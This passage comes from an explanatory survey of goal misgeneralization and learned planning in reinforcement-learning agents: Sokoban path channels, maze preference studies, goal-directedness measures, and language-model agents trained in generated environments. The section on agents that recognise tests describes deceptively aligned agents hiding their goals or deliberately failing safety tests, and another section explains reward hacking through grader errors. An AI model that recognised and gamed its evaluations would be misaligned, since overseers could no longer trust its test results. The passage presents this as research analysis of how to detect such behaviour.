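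They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them guide its actions. They looked for plans with two kinds of probe. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen. The only input to each probe was the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, after the last of the three runs. These probes were far more accurate than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict the agent's moves.

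The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. The main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists of examples like these. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra runs. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those runs, as expected if the network was using the time to plan.

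To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for an answer. Adding the probe's weights w to the activations g raises that score:

g′ = g + w

With two activations instead of 32, suppose g is (2, 1) and the weights for "right" are (1, −1). The score for "right" is 2 − 1 = 1. After the edit, the activations are (3, 0) and the score is 3.

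The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
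|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success with random weights varied widely between sets, so the exact gaps are uncertain, especially for boxes in the first layer. But the edits generally worked much better than chance, and in the examples the probes showed a new plan as well as new moves.

The agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time also developed alongside its plans. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better a saved version's plans could be decoded with the probes, the more additional levels that version solved when given five steps to think.

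This agent plans, but it doesn't learn within an episode the way the Adaptive Agent does. It sees the whole board from the start and has no hidden rules to discover, so it needs memory only to continue a calculation. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to help networks search in this way.

### Readable but barely used

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network in 2024 and tested it on difficult standard levels instead of hand-made ones. Their probe for box movements was at least 90 per cent accurate even 50 steps ahead. They also probed for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next, then measured how often editing each representation changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction score in the table is an F1 score, which combines the share of actual cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

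| Property | Prediction score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box was about as easy to predict as the agent's direction, but editing either representation rarely had any effect. Editing the representation of box movements did have an effect, but those edits often failed when they would have trapped a box. Once the editing stopped, the network usually made a better plan and followed it.

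The network also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. The researchers attribute most of these circles to a need for more computing time. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Training had thus taught the network to give up a little reward to gain time to improve its plan.

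They did not find a value for each plan, or any other mechanism for comparing complete plans and picking the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this explicit sense.

### From plans to the rule that makes them

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plans. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Fifty-nine of the network's 96 channels carry paths. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels.

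When a box stands a few squares to the left of a target, the network first marks "right" on squares next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then copy these marks to neighbouring squares on each run, so that one segment grows forward and the other backward until they meet. A wall in between produces negative values, which the same weights spread back along the segment, erasing it and leaving room for another route. If two routes share a square, the channels for their different directions suppress each other there, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 boards.

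The researchers could label 75 of the network's 96 channels. This fits the diversity hypothesis, since the network trained on hundreds of thousands of generated levels, but it doesn't test the hypothesis, because they didn't compare this network with ones trained on fewer levels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim this network shows that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. In their view, the strength of a path works as a learned value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network follows the strongest path. The training reward subtracts 0.1 per step, but a long path can be as strong as a short one, so this value differs from the reward. The network usually takes the shorter path only because its two segments meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose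 the longer of two paths. The critic probably does account for length, by counting the squares on the planned paths. As in CoinRun, the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions have learned different things from the same reward.

The case for calling this a learned optimizer is strong if search includes growing several partial routes and discarding the blocked ones, but weaker if the definition requires an explicit objective that scores the options. Path strength ranks moves, much as the belief table ranks doors, but it also depends on built-in biases toward some directions, and the 2024 study tested for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. Even if this does count as a learned optimizer, its mismatch with the reward is harmless, because the agent still pushes boxes onto targets, usually by a short route. It is therefore not an example of an agent competently pursuing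 a wrong goal.

### A plan, a target and an objective

A plan is a route through one level and a target is a place in one maze, so both change when the level does. A persistent objective would make the agent treat targets or cheese as worth reaching in every level. To locate one, researchers would need an edit that changes which outcomes the agent seeks across many levels without changing its beliefs about where things are.

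None of the edits described above clearly does this. Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the outcome, and Mini and colleagues changed the apparent position of the cheese. The corner edit comes closer because it made the mouse favour a different destination, but it worked in only one direction.

The best candidate for something like an objective is the set of connections in the Sokoban network that start backward paths at the targets, which are the same in every level. Researchers could change these connections so that the paths started at another kind of square. If the agent then pushed boxes onto those squares in level after level, and still planned well, the connections would be working much like an objective. They might only link one colour of square to the start of a path, which is simpler than what people usually mean by a goal.

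Nobody appears to have published interventions of this kind on an XLand agent, or any comparable study of the Adaptive Agent. Mikulik and colleagues examined meta-learned networks only on small prediction and bandit tasks, and the comparison concerned the information the networks tracked, not what they valued. The Sokoban methods would be hard to scale up. The Sokoban network views the board from above and has separate activations for each square, which makes its plans easy to read off. An XLand agent views the world through a moving camera, so no part of its network needs to correspond to a fixed place.

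The Adaptive Agent also learns within an episode, so its activations change when it discovers a rule as well as when the world changes, and editing them might alter what it has learned instead of what it values. Clearing its memory would help separate the two. A preference that reappeared in every new episode, whatever goal the agent received and whatever it had learned before, would have to come from the weights.

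## Finding out which goal an agent learned

Nobody appears to have located an objective inside an XLand agent, so for now researchers have to infer its goal from what it does. Its behaviour is informative only on disambiguating tasks, where the goals it might have learned lead to different actions.

### Comparing candidate goals

Suppose designers tell an agent to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, but suspect it has learned to put the pyramid near anything yellow. They could test this in five steps.

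1. List the candidate goals. Here, goal A is "near the yellow sphere" and goal B is "near the closest yellow object".
2. Build new worlds in which the candidates require different actions, for instance by placing a yellow cube closer to the pyramid than the sphere is.
3. Check separately that the agent can do what each candidate requires. If it can't reach the sphere even when there is no cube, its failure to go there reveals nothing about its goal.
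4. Vary whatever should not matter, such as the colour of the floor and the side on which the cube stands.
5. Estimate how often an agent with each goal would make each choice, and compare these estimates with what the agent does.

Designers can more easily check what an agent is able to do if it receives its goal as an input, because they can ask it directly to put the pyramid near the cube.

The comparison uses probabilities because even an agent with the intended goal makes mistakes. Suppose an agent with goal A would take the pyramid to the sphere in 90 per cent of these worlds, and an agent with goal B in 20 per cent. In ten worlds, the agent goes to the sphere eight times and to the cube twice. The likelihood ratio is

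(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) ≈ 2,600

These choices are about 2,600 times as probable under goal A as under goal B. Each trip to the sphere multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4.5, and each trip to the cube divides them by 8. Someone who first thought B was 100 times as likely as A should now think A is about 26 times as likely as B. The calculation treats the choices as independent, so ten runs in the same world would be weaker evidence than one run in each of ten worlds.

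If the worlds contain no cube, an agent with either goal is equally likely to go to the sphere, so no number of trips changes the odds between the two goals. This is why a high score on held-out tasks does not identify a goal. For example, the CoinRun agent would do well on any number of new levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

### Accidents, skill and distractions

A good estimate of what each goal predicts has to allow for agents reaching an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who studied the choice between a gem and a line, placed an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line. An agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80 per cent of mazes as a full preference for it. They also removed dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other.

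The researchers measured skill separately from preference, because a skilled agent with no preference and an agent that wanders at random can both split their choices evenly. They counted the steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents averaged about 4 steps, and randomly moving agents about 96. Several agents had no preference between the red line and the yellow gem but still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a blue one, some agents lost part of their skill, so their choices in those mazes are weaker evidence about their goals.

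Researchers can also score an agent on the suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this on distinguishing levels, with proxy scores they had not used in training. They found it hard to write such a score for Keys and Chests, so they counted the keys the mouse carried. These levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably prioritizing keys too much.

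Deciding in advance what counts as failure also helps. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but did not specify how low the reward has to be for an agent to count as misgeneralizing.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids shown to it as text. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was probably not relying on a particular layout.

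A useless key affected the model's behaviour. In one set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, although there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to the key should take each path about half the time. In other grids with a useless key, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association.

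### The preferences of 298 maze agents

Brown and Young compared preferences on a much larger scale, using maze agents without memory. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object. The objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses or rings in black, red or blue. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy to reach a different red or black object. This gave 96 agents trained in two stages, and 108 agents in all.

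Each test maze contained two objects, drawn from 24 kinds. One of the colours and two of the shapes were new to these agents. The researchers recorded how often an agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They then gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo formula that rates chess players:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means a 76 per cent chance of being chosen. If a cross leads a ring by 200 points and the ring leads a plus by 200, the agent should choose the cross over the plus 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses.

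Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in an average of 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This average covers 298 agents: the 108 already described and 190 whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward. It excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

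Agents trained on a combination of colour and shape valued the two unequally. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Shape usually outweighed colour across the one-stage agents. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, influenced their choices least.

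Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. To check that the first stage caused this, the researchers compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Including a feature only in the first goal increased the agent's later preference for that feature, whether or not the two goals shared their other feature.

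If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature but produced a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could substantially change the final preferences.

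Most of the second-stage mazes didn't penalize the agents for keeping their old preferences. In mazes with only one object, an agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost nothing. Old preferences might persist less in XLand, where an agent often has to ignore objects it had to seek for earlier goals. Habits that later tasks don't penalize, such as throwing objects around when stuck, might still persist strongly.

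### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table that describes how quickly the network learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The probability that a simulated agent reaches a lone object rises with its value, as eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

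The method simulates training on these ten numbers. In each stage, it adjusts w in the direction that most increases the sum of the simulated agent's success and a term that keeps the agent's choices from becoming completely certain. The next stage starts from the resulting w. Without distractors, a stage run to completion raises the current goal's value to a fixed level, and the more salient of the goal's features gets a larger share of the increase.

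For example, suppose the fixed level is 5, cross has a strength of 4, every other feature has a strength of 1, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Training on a red cross from zero gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. Training on a red diamond from zero instead gives red and diamond 2.5 each. If the simulated agent then trains on a red cross, that object already has a value of 2.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 2.5, of which the cross shape gets 2.

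| Simulated training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

This simple rule reproduces the persistence of blue and diamond, the strengthening of red, and the weaker preference for crosses after training on a red diamond. It also suggests why some real agents' performance did not drop when their goal changed: they already valued a feature of the new goal, so they earned reward from the start.

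The researchers fitted 57 numbers, including the entries of S, to the choices of many agents at once. On the data used for the fit, the method correctly predicted the more popular object for 87.7 per cent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0 per cent when they removed the "neither" outcome and compared only the two objects.

Tests on agents the method was not fitted to are better evidence that it can predict. The next table gives the average loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. For the middle column, the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories at a time. For the last column, they fitted the method to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents.

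| Information used | Held-back histories | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions that ignored the early stages of training were clearly worse, so predictions of what an agent will pursue should take all of its training into account. Knowing the order of the stages improved predictions little on average, although it mattered for particular pairs of goals.

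These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with only one agent trained per history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed alone can reverse a preference, so two agents with the same history may differ in ways the method cannot predict. The method also needs a list of features that preferences might depend on. Colours and shapes are obvious choices for these mazes, but an XLand agent could also respond to distances, other players or hidden rules. No one has shown that the method works for agents that learn within an episode.

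### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

A different kind of measure estimates how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats a goal as a way of predicting actions, as Langosco and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices. It predicts the agent's actions from the goal, assuming the level of competence that best fits the agent, and measures how much better those predictions are than random guessing.

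Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" gives a probability of 0.8 to moves towards it, while random guessing gives 0.5 to either move. The mouse's score is the difference between the average logarithms of these probabilities:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the measure shows whether the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

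Good performance on an easy task is poor evidence of a goal. In a small grid-world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and tested the best policy at each size. As the area grew, the policy's score for the official goal fell, because more policies would have done well. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the area and so appeared to be aiming for that part alone.

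The measure also does not reliably separate a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. In the lamp example, an agent that wants the light would look at least as interested in pressing the button. Researchers would have to disconnect the button from the lamp to find out whether the agent pursues the light or the button press.

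The score also depends on which variables the researchers include. An agent that strongly pursues something they did not measure may still score low, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal. Changing the environment can also alter the score, because the agent then meets different situations.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* does not separate motivation from skill, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do. They define goal-directedness as

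(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of the agent's abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. The researchers tested its skills on smaller tasks, such as estimating the height of one block, and used the results to simulate how well it would do with full effort.

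Most of the language models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks fewer times than they did when measuring was the whole task. A score below 1 might mean that a model makes little effort or that it is partly pursuing something else, and the formula does not show which. For meta-learned agents, the useful part is testing abilities on separate tasks, since an agent that scores badly may simply lack one of the skills.

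These measures are hard to validate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) trained classifiers to recognize goal-directed policies, but the results depended on the classifiers' settings, and clear examples to check them against were hard to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure is possible, because a score describes only how well a particular model fits a system. Even if that is true, a model that correctly predicts an agent's choices in new situations would be useful to designers.

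### Why choices may not settle the goal

Goal A can be wrong even with a likelihood ratio of 2,600 to 1 over goal B, because the agent may have learned a goal that nobody listed. For example, an agent with goal C, "near any sphere", might go to the yellow sphere in 80 per cent of the test worlds. Eight trips to that sphere in ten tests would then be about 1.6 times as likely under C as under A. Researchers can't list every goal, but they can guard against such omissions by checking how well the leading candidate predicts choices in new kinds of worlds, such as ones with a purple sphere.

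Even a complete list would not always help. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and one of its basic results is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes:

- If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits whatever the agent does.
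- Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes nothing about which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The environment may not contain a choice on which two different reward functions disagree.

Changing the units has no practical consequences, but a wrong goal can stay hidden if the agent never faces a choice that would reveal it. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the environments can remove this last cause of ambiguity. Suppose an agent prefers a coin to a wall and a wall to an empty square. We can set the coin's value at 1 and the empty square's at 0, so the wall's value lies somewhere in between. If the agent prefers the wall to a gamble with equal chances of the coin and the empty square, the wall is worth more than 0.5. Each further choice of this kind can halve the remaining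 range, so ten choices in all can narrow it to about a thousandth.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reach a similar result for agents whose training objective also rewards varied actions. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function up to a constant. These results assume that the agent maximizes a reward function and does it well. Arghal and colleagues doubt that the necessary assumptions hold for language-model agents. The assumptions are also doubtful for XLand agents, which make mistakes and may follow several local standards.

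Designers don't always need to know the exact reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is enough if every remaining candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended use. Designers can rely on this only if they know what that use will involve. For example, "get the coin" and "run right" lead to the same outcome only while the coin is at the right end of the level.

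An agent's beliefs add further uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that has a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of two treatments on its usual patients. The system then must treat people whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data equally well. For these new patients, one model gives the first treatment an average result of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other model gives 0.8 and 0.4. We can't predict which treatment the system will choose without knowing which model it has learned. Its earlier behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new circumstances were already common in the old data.

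Probing can help distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's activations to reconstruct a rough map of where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been good moves on the reconstructed map. Some of these moves would fit the map by chance, and changing the activations in a single layer did not redirect the model, so the evidence that it acted on this map is incomplete. Still, the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a different goal.

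An agent can choose consistently without having an inner objective. Brown and Young's scores summarize what their agents chose, but a network could make the same choices by turning more strongly towards cross-like shapes than towards red ones, without comparing outcomes. Their study is good evidence that training leaves agents with stable preferences that nobody selected, but it doesn't show that these agents are learned optimizers. The agents also can't learn within an episode.

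### Agents that recognize the test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. A deceptively aligned agent would not, because it does what training rewards only so that it can pursue a different goal later. As Arghal and colleagues note, it could also fail a safety test on purpose if failing served its goal, so even the separate check on ability could mislead.

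To hide its goal during tests, an agent would have to know what behaviour its designers are looking for, and that they may change its weights or decide not to use it. It would also have to tell tests apart from situations in which it can safely pursue its own goal.

Tests can be almost worthless even if the agent recognizes only some of them. Suppose an agent with goal B recognizes half of the ten test worlds, at random, and behaves in those as an agent with goal A would. It then takes the pyramid to the sphere 55 per cent of the time (half of 90 per cent plus half of 20). Eight trips to the sphere in ten worlds would then favour goal A by only 2.5 to 1, instead of 2,600 to 1. If the agent recognized every test, the ratio would be 1 to 1.

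An agent can also behave differently in tests without deception. If every test world has a floor colour that was rare in training, the agent might respond to that colour without having a concept of a test. Designers can reduce this risk by building tests from the same components as ordinary tasks and mixing the two together.

An XLand agent has little opportunity to learn what deceptive alignment requires it to know. It sees a simulated world and a description of its goal, neither of which refers to weights, designers or deployment. Its memory is also erased between episodes, and knowing about its training would not help it earn more reward in a game. Language models can read about all of these things, and researchers have begun to measure how often the models recognize that they are being tested.

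## What carries over to language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes, such as searching a shop's stock or running code, and returns the results as text. When designers train such an agent by reinforcement learning on large sets of generated tasks, most parts of the XLand set-up have a counterpart.

| Part | Adaptive Agent | Language-model agent |
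|---|---|---|
| Goal input | An encoded formula | Instructions in the prompt |
| Memory | Internal activity of the network | Text in the context window |
| Task distribution | Generated worlds, games and hidden rules | Generated websites, databases and games |
| Reward | A program that checks the formula | Test code, a judging model, or both |
| Knowledge before training | None from outside XLand | Whatever the model learned from human text |

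The difference in the last row matters most. The Adaptive Agent learned everything it knew from XLand, whereas a language model has been trained on text about coins, cheating and AI training before it receives its first reward.

### Environments written by a language model

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "agentic environment" to mean a simulated real-world scenario that a model can interact with. Researchers use such environments to train and test agents, but building them by hand is slow, and some hand-built collections contain only three or five environments.

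Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments. Starting from 100 popular website names, the model described 1,000 services, such as online shops, and made up ten tasks for each. It then designed a database for each service, filled it with sample records, and wrote tools for an agent to look up or change those records. Whenever the generated code crashed, the pipeline sent the error back to the model for correction, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and a hundred environments cost about $57 to make.

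*AutoForge* (2025) starts from existing tool documentation and has a model build a database and the functions that change it. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Training on runs in these simulated environments also improved models' performance on some real services. However, a simulated response may contradict an earlier one, whereas a database keeps its records consistent.

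Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on 526 of their environments and tested them on three benchmarks not used in training. The middle-sized model's score on a tool-use benchmark rose from 53.8 to 65.9. Training the smallest model on only ten environments made it much worse, training it on 100 brought large gains, and training it on 526 improved it further. Training on more environments therefore helped here, as it did in Cobbe and colleagues' mazes.

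The services cover different subjects, but the designers fixed some features across all of them. The pipeline aims to make every task solvable with the tools provided, and the agent is always logged in. An agent could therefore learn the proxy goal of completing the task with whatever tools it can reach, since it would rarely if ever meet a task where it should stop and ask for access. More services from the same pipeline would neither reveal nor correct this proxy. The researchers did not test for it, and a language model may have learned more careful habits elsewhere.

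### Graders that make mistakes

XLand's reward program can check exactly whether a purple sphere is near a yellow one. Success is harder to define for a task such as sorting out a customer's order. For each task, Wang and colleagues generated a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work. A judging model then assigns the reward based on this comparison and the record of the agent's actions: 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one, and usually 0 otherwise.

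They added the judging model because the generated services have bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74 and 83 per cent of them. By their estimates, the bugs blocked 14 and 11.5 per cent of the tasks. A strict checking program would count those tasks as the agent's failures. The next table gives scores on the tool-use benchmark after training with different graders.

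| Grader used in training | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| Judging model alone | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Checking program alone | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Both | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

The small model ended up worse than before training when the judging model was its only grader. Combining the two graders worked best, but the combination still makes mistakes. When three judging models each graded 100 runs five times, the reward flipped between gradings 9.2 per cent of the time with the most consistent judge and 23.7 per cent with the least consistent.

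Occasional mistakes can have a large effect because of how the training method uses rewards. It runs the agent 16 times on the same task and compares each run's reward R with the others:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the actions in a run more probable when A is positive and less probable when it is negative. If eight of the 16 runs succeed, each success has an A of 1. Now suppose all 16 fail, but the judge passes one by mistake. The average is 1/16, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the mistaken pass gets an A of about 3.9. Training then reinforces whatever fooled the judge almost four times as strongly as it reinforces a success when half the runs succeed. Hard tasks give the most opportunity for this, and each of the three models never solved about a quarter of its tasks during training.

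If an agent learns behaviour that the grader wrongly passes, the fault is in the reward, so this is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) guard against it in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* by having a second model or a program remove runs that the environment wrongly marked as successful. This check misses any error that the second model or program also makes.

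A side effect reported in *Agent World Model* helps test the distinction. On benchmark cases that test whether a model avoids made-up tool calls, the medium model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, while the large model's score barely changed. The researchers think the drop probably comes from a rule that ended the run with a reward of −1 whenever the agent's output was not a correctly formatted tool call. This rule always encourages tool use and penalizes refusals.

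A misspecified reward explains the agent's behavior, which could be mistaken for a wrongly learned goal of calling tools at every opportunity. The reward would have penalized even a justified refusal. The task distribution hid this problem because refusing was never the right response in the generated tasks. Adding tasks where it was right would not have helped unless the researchers also changed the formatting rule. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin was enough because the reward was already correct.

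### Meta-reinforcement learning in the context window

Several teams have trained language models to learn better from their context when they have to find the information themselves.

Tajwar and colleagues used ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, a murder mystery, a customer-service problem and Battleship. They had a model attempt each task many times, then trained it to prefer its best run to a randomly chosen worse one. The trained model also did better on kinds of task it had not trained on, learning from the feedback it got during each task.

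To decide which tasks to practise, they divide the spread of a model's scores on a task by its average score. For a task scored 1 or 0 that the model solves with probability p, this comes to

√(p(1 − p)) / p

The result is 1 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.33 for one it solves 90 per cent of the time, and 0 for one it always solves. Choosing tasks this way saves computing time, but it has the same flaw as the regret estimates in Keys and Chests. If an agent always passes a task by following a proxy, its scores don't vary, so the method treats the task as fully learned.

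Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Adaptive Agent's training in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their model played the same game three times in a row, with the full record of earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded. They ignored rewards for partial progress, partly to prevent reward hacking. They trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested on two unfamiliar games, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 on both.

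This is good evidence of learning within an episode, since a fixed strategy for Hangman is no use in a maze. But in every game, whatever the agent has to find out, such as its opponent's habits, stays the same for all three attempts. An agent could learn to rely on this, and might then recover badly if a rule changed between attempts, as the belief-table program did when the reward moved to another door.

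Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, also allow three attempts but stop after the first success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by their agent and by the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

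| Task and training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, meta-RL | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, meta-RL | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping, meta-RL | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, the meta-RL agent does worse than the ordinary agent on its first attempt and much better afterwards. Its training objective by default weights each attempt 0.6 times as much as the one before, so later successes can make up for a weaker start. If a success counts as 1, the meta-RL agent scores 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 ≈ 0.60 in Minesweeper, and the ordinary agent scores about 0.54.

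The Adaptive Agent's first-trial scores, by contrast, did not depend on how many trials it expected. The language model may have started weaker because it gave up some early success to learn more, or because training on three attempts left it less practice at winning on the first. In either case, exploration helps the agent earn reward. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep exploring when it had nothing to gain.

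They also provide little evidence about the other two claims. A model that writes "last time the mine was in the corner, so I will start elsewhere" is comparing options in some sense, but none of the three teams looked for an internal standard it uses to rank them. The teams also didn't build tasks where the intended goal and a plausible proxy require different behaviour, so success on new games is evidence of skill but not of which goal the model pursues.

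### SIMA 2: a language model inside generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that combines the two lines of work. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that takes a game's screen as input and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on recordings of people playing in commercial video games and research environments, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. It solved about twice as many tasks as its predecessor in the games it trained on. In Minecraft, which it had not played in training, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

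SIMA 2 can follow open-ended instructions that XLand's formulas could not express. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. It also followed instructions in French, Mandarin, emojis and sketches, although its gameplay training used only English.

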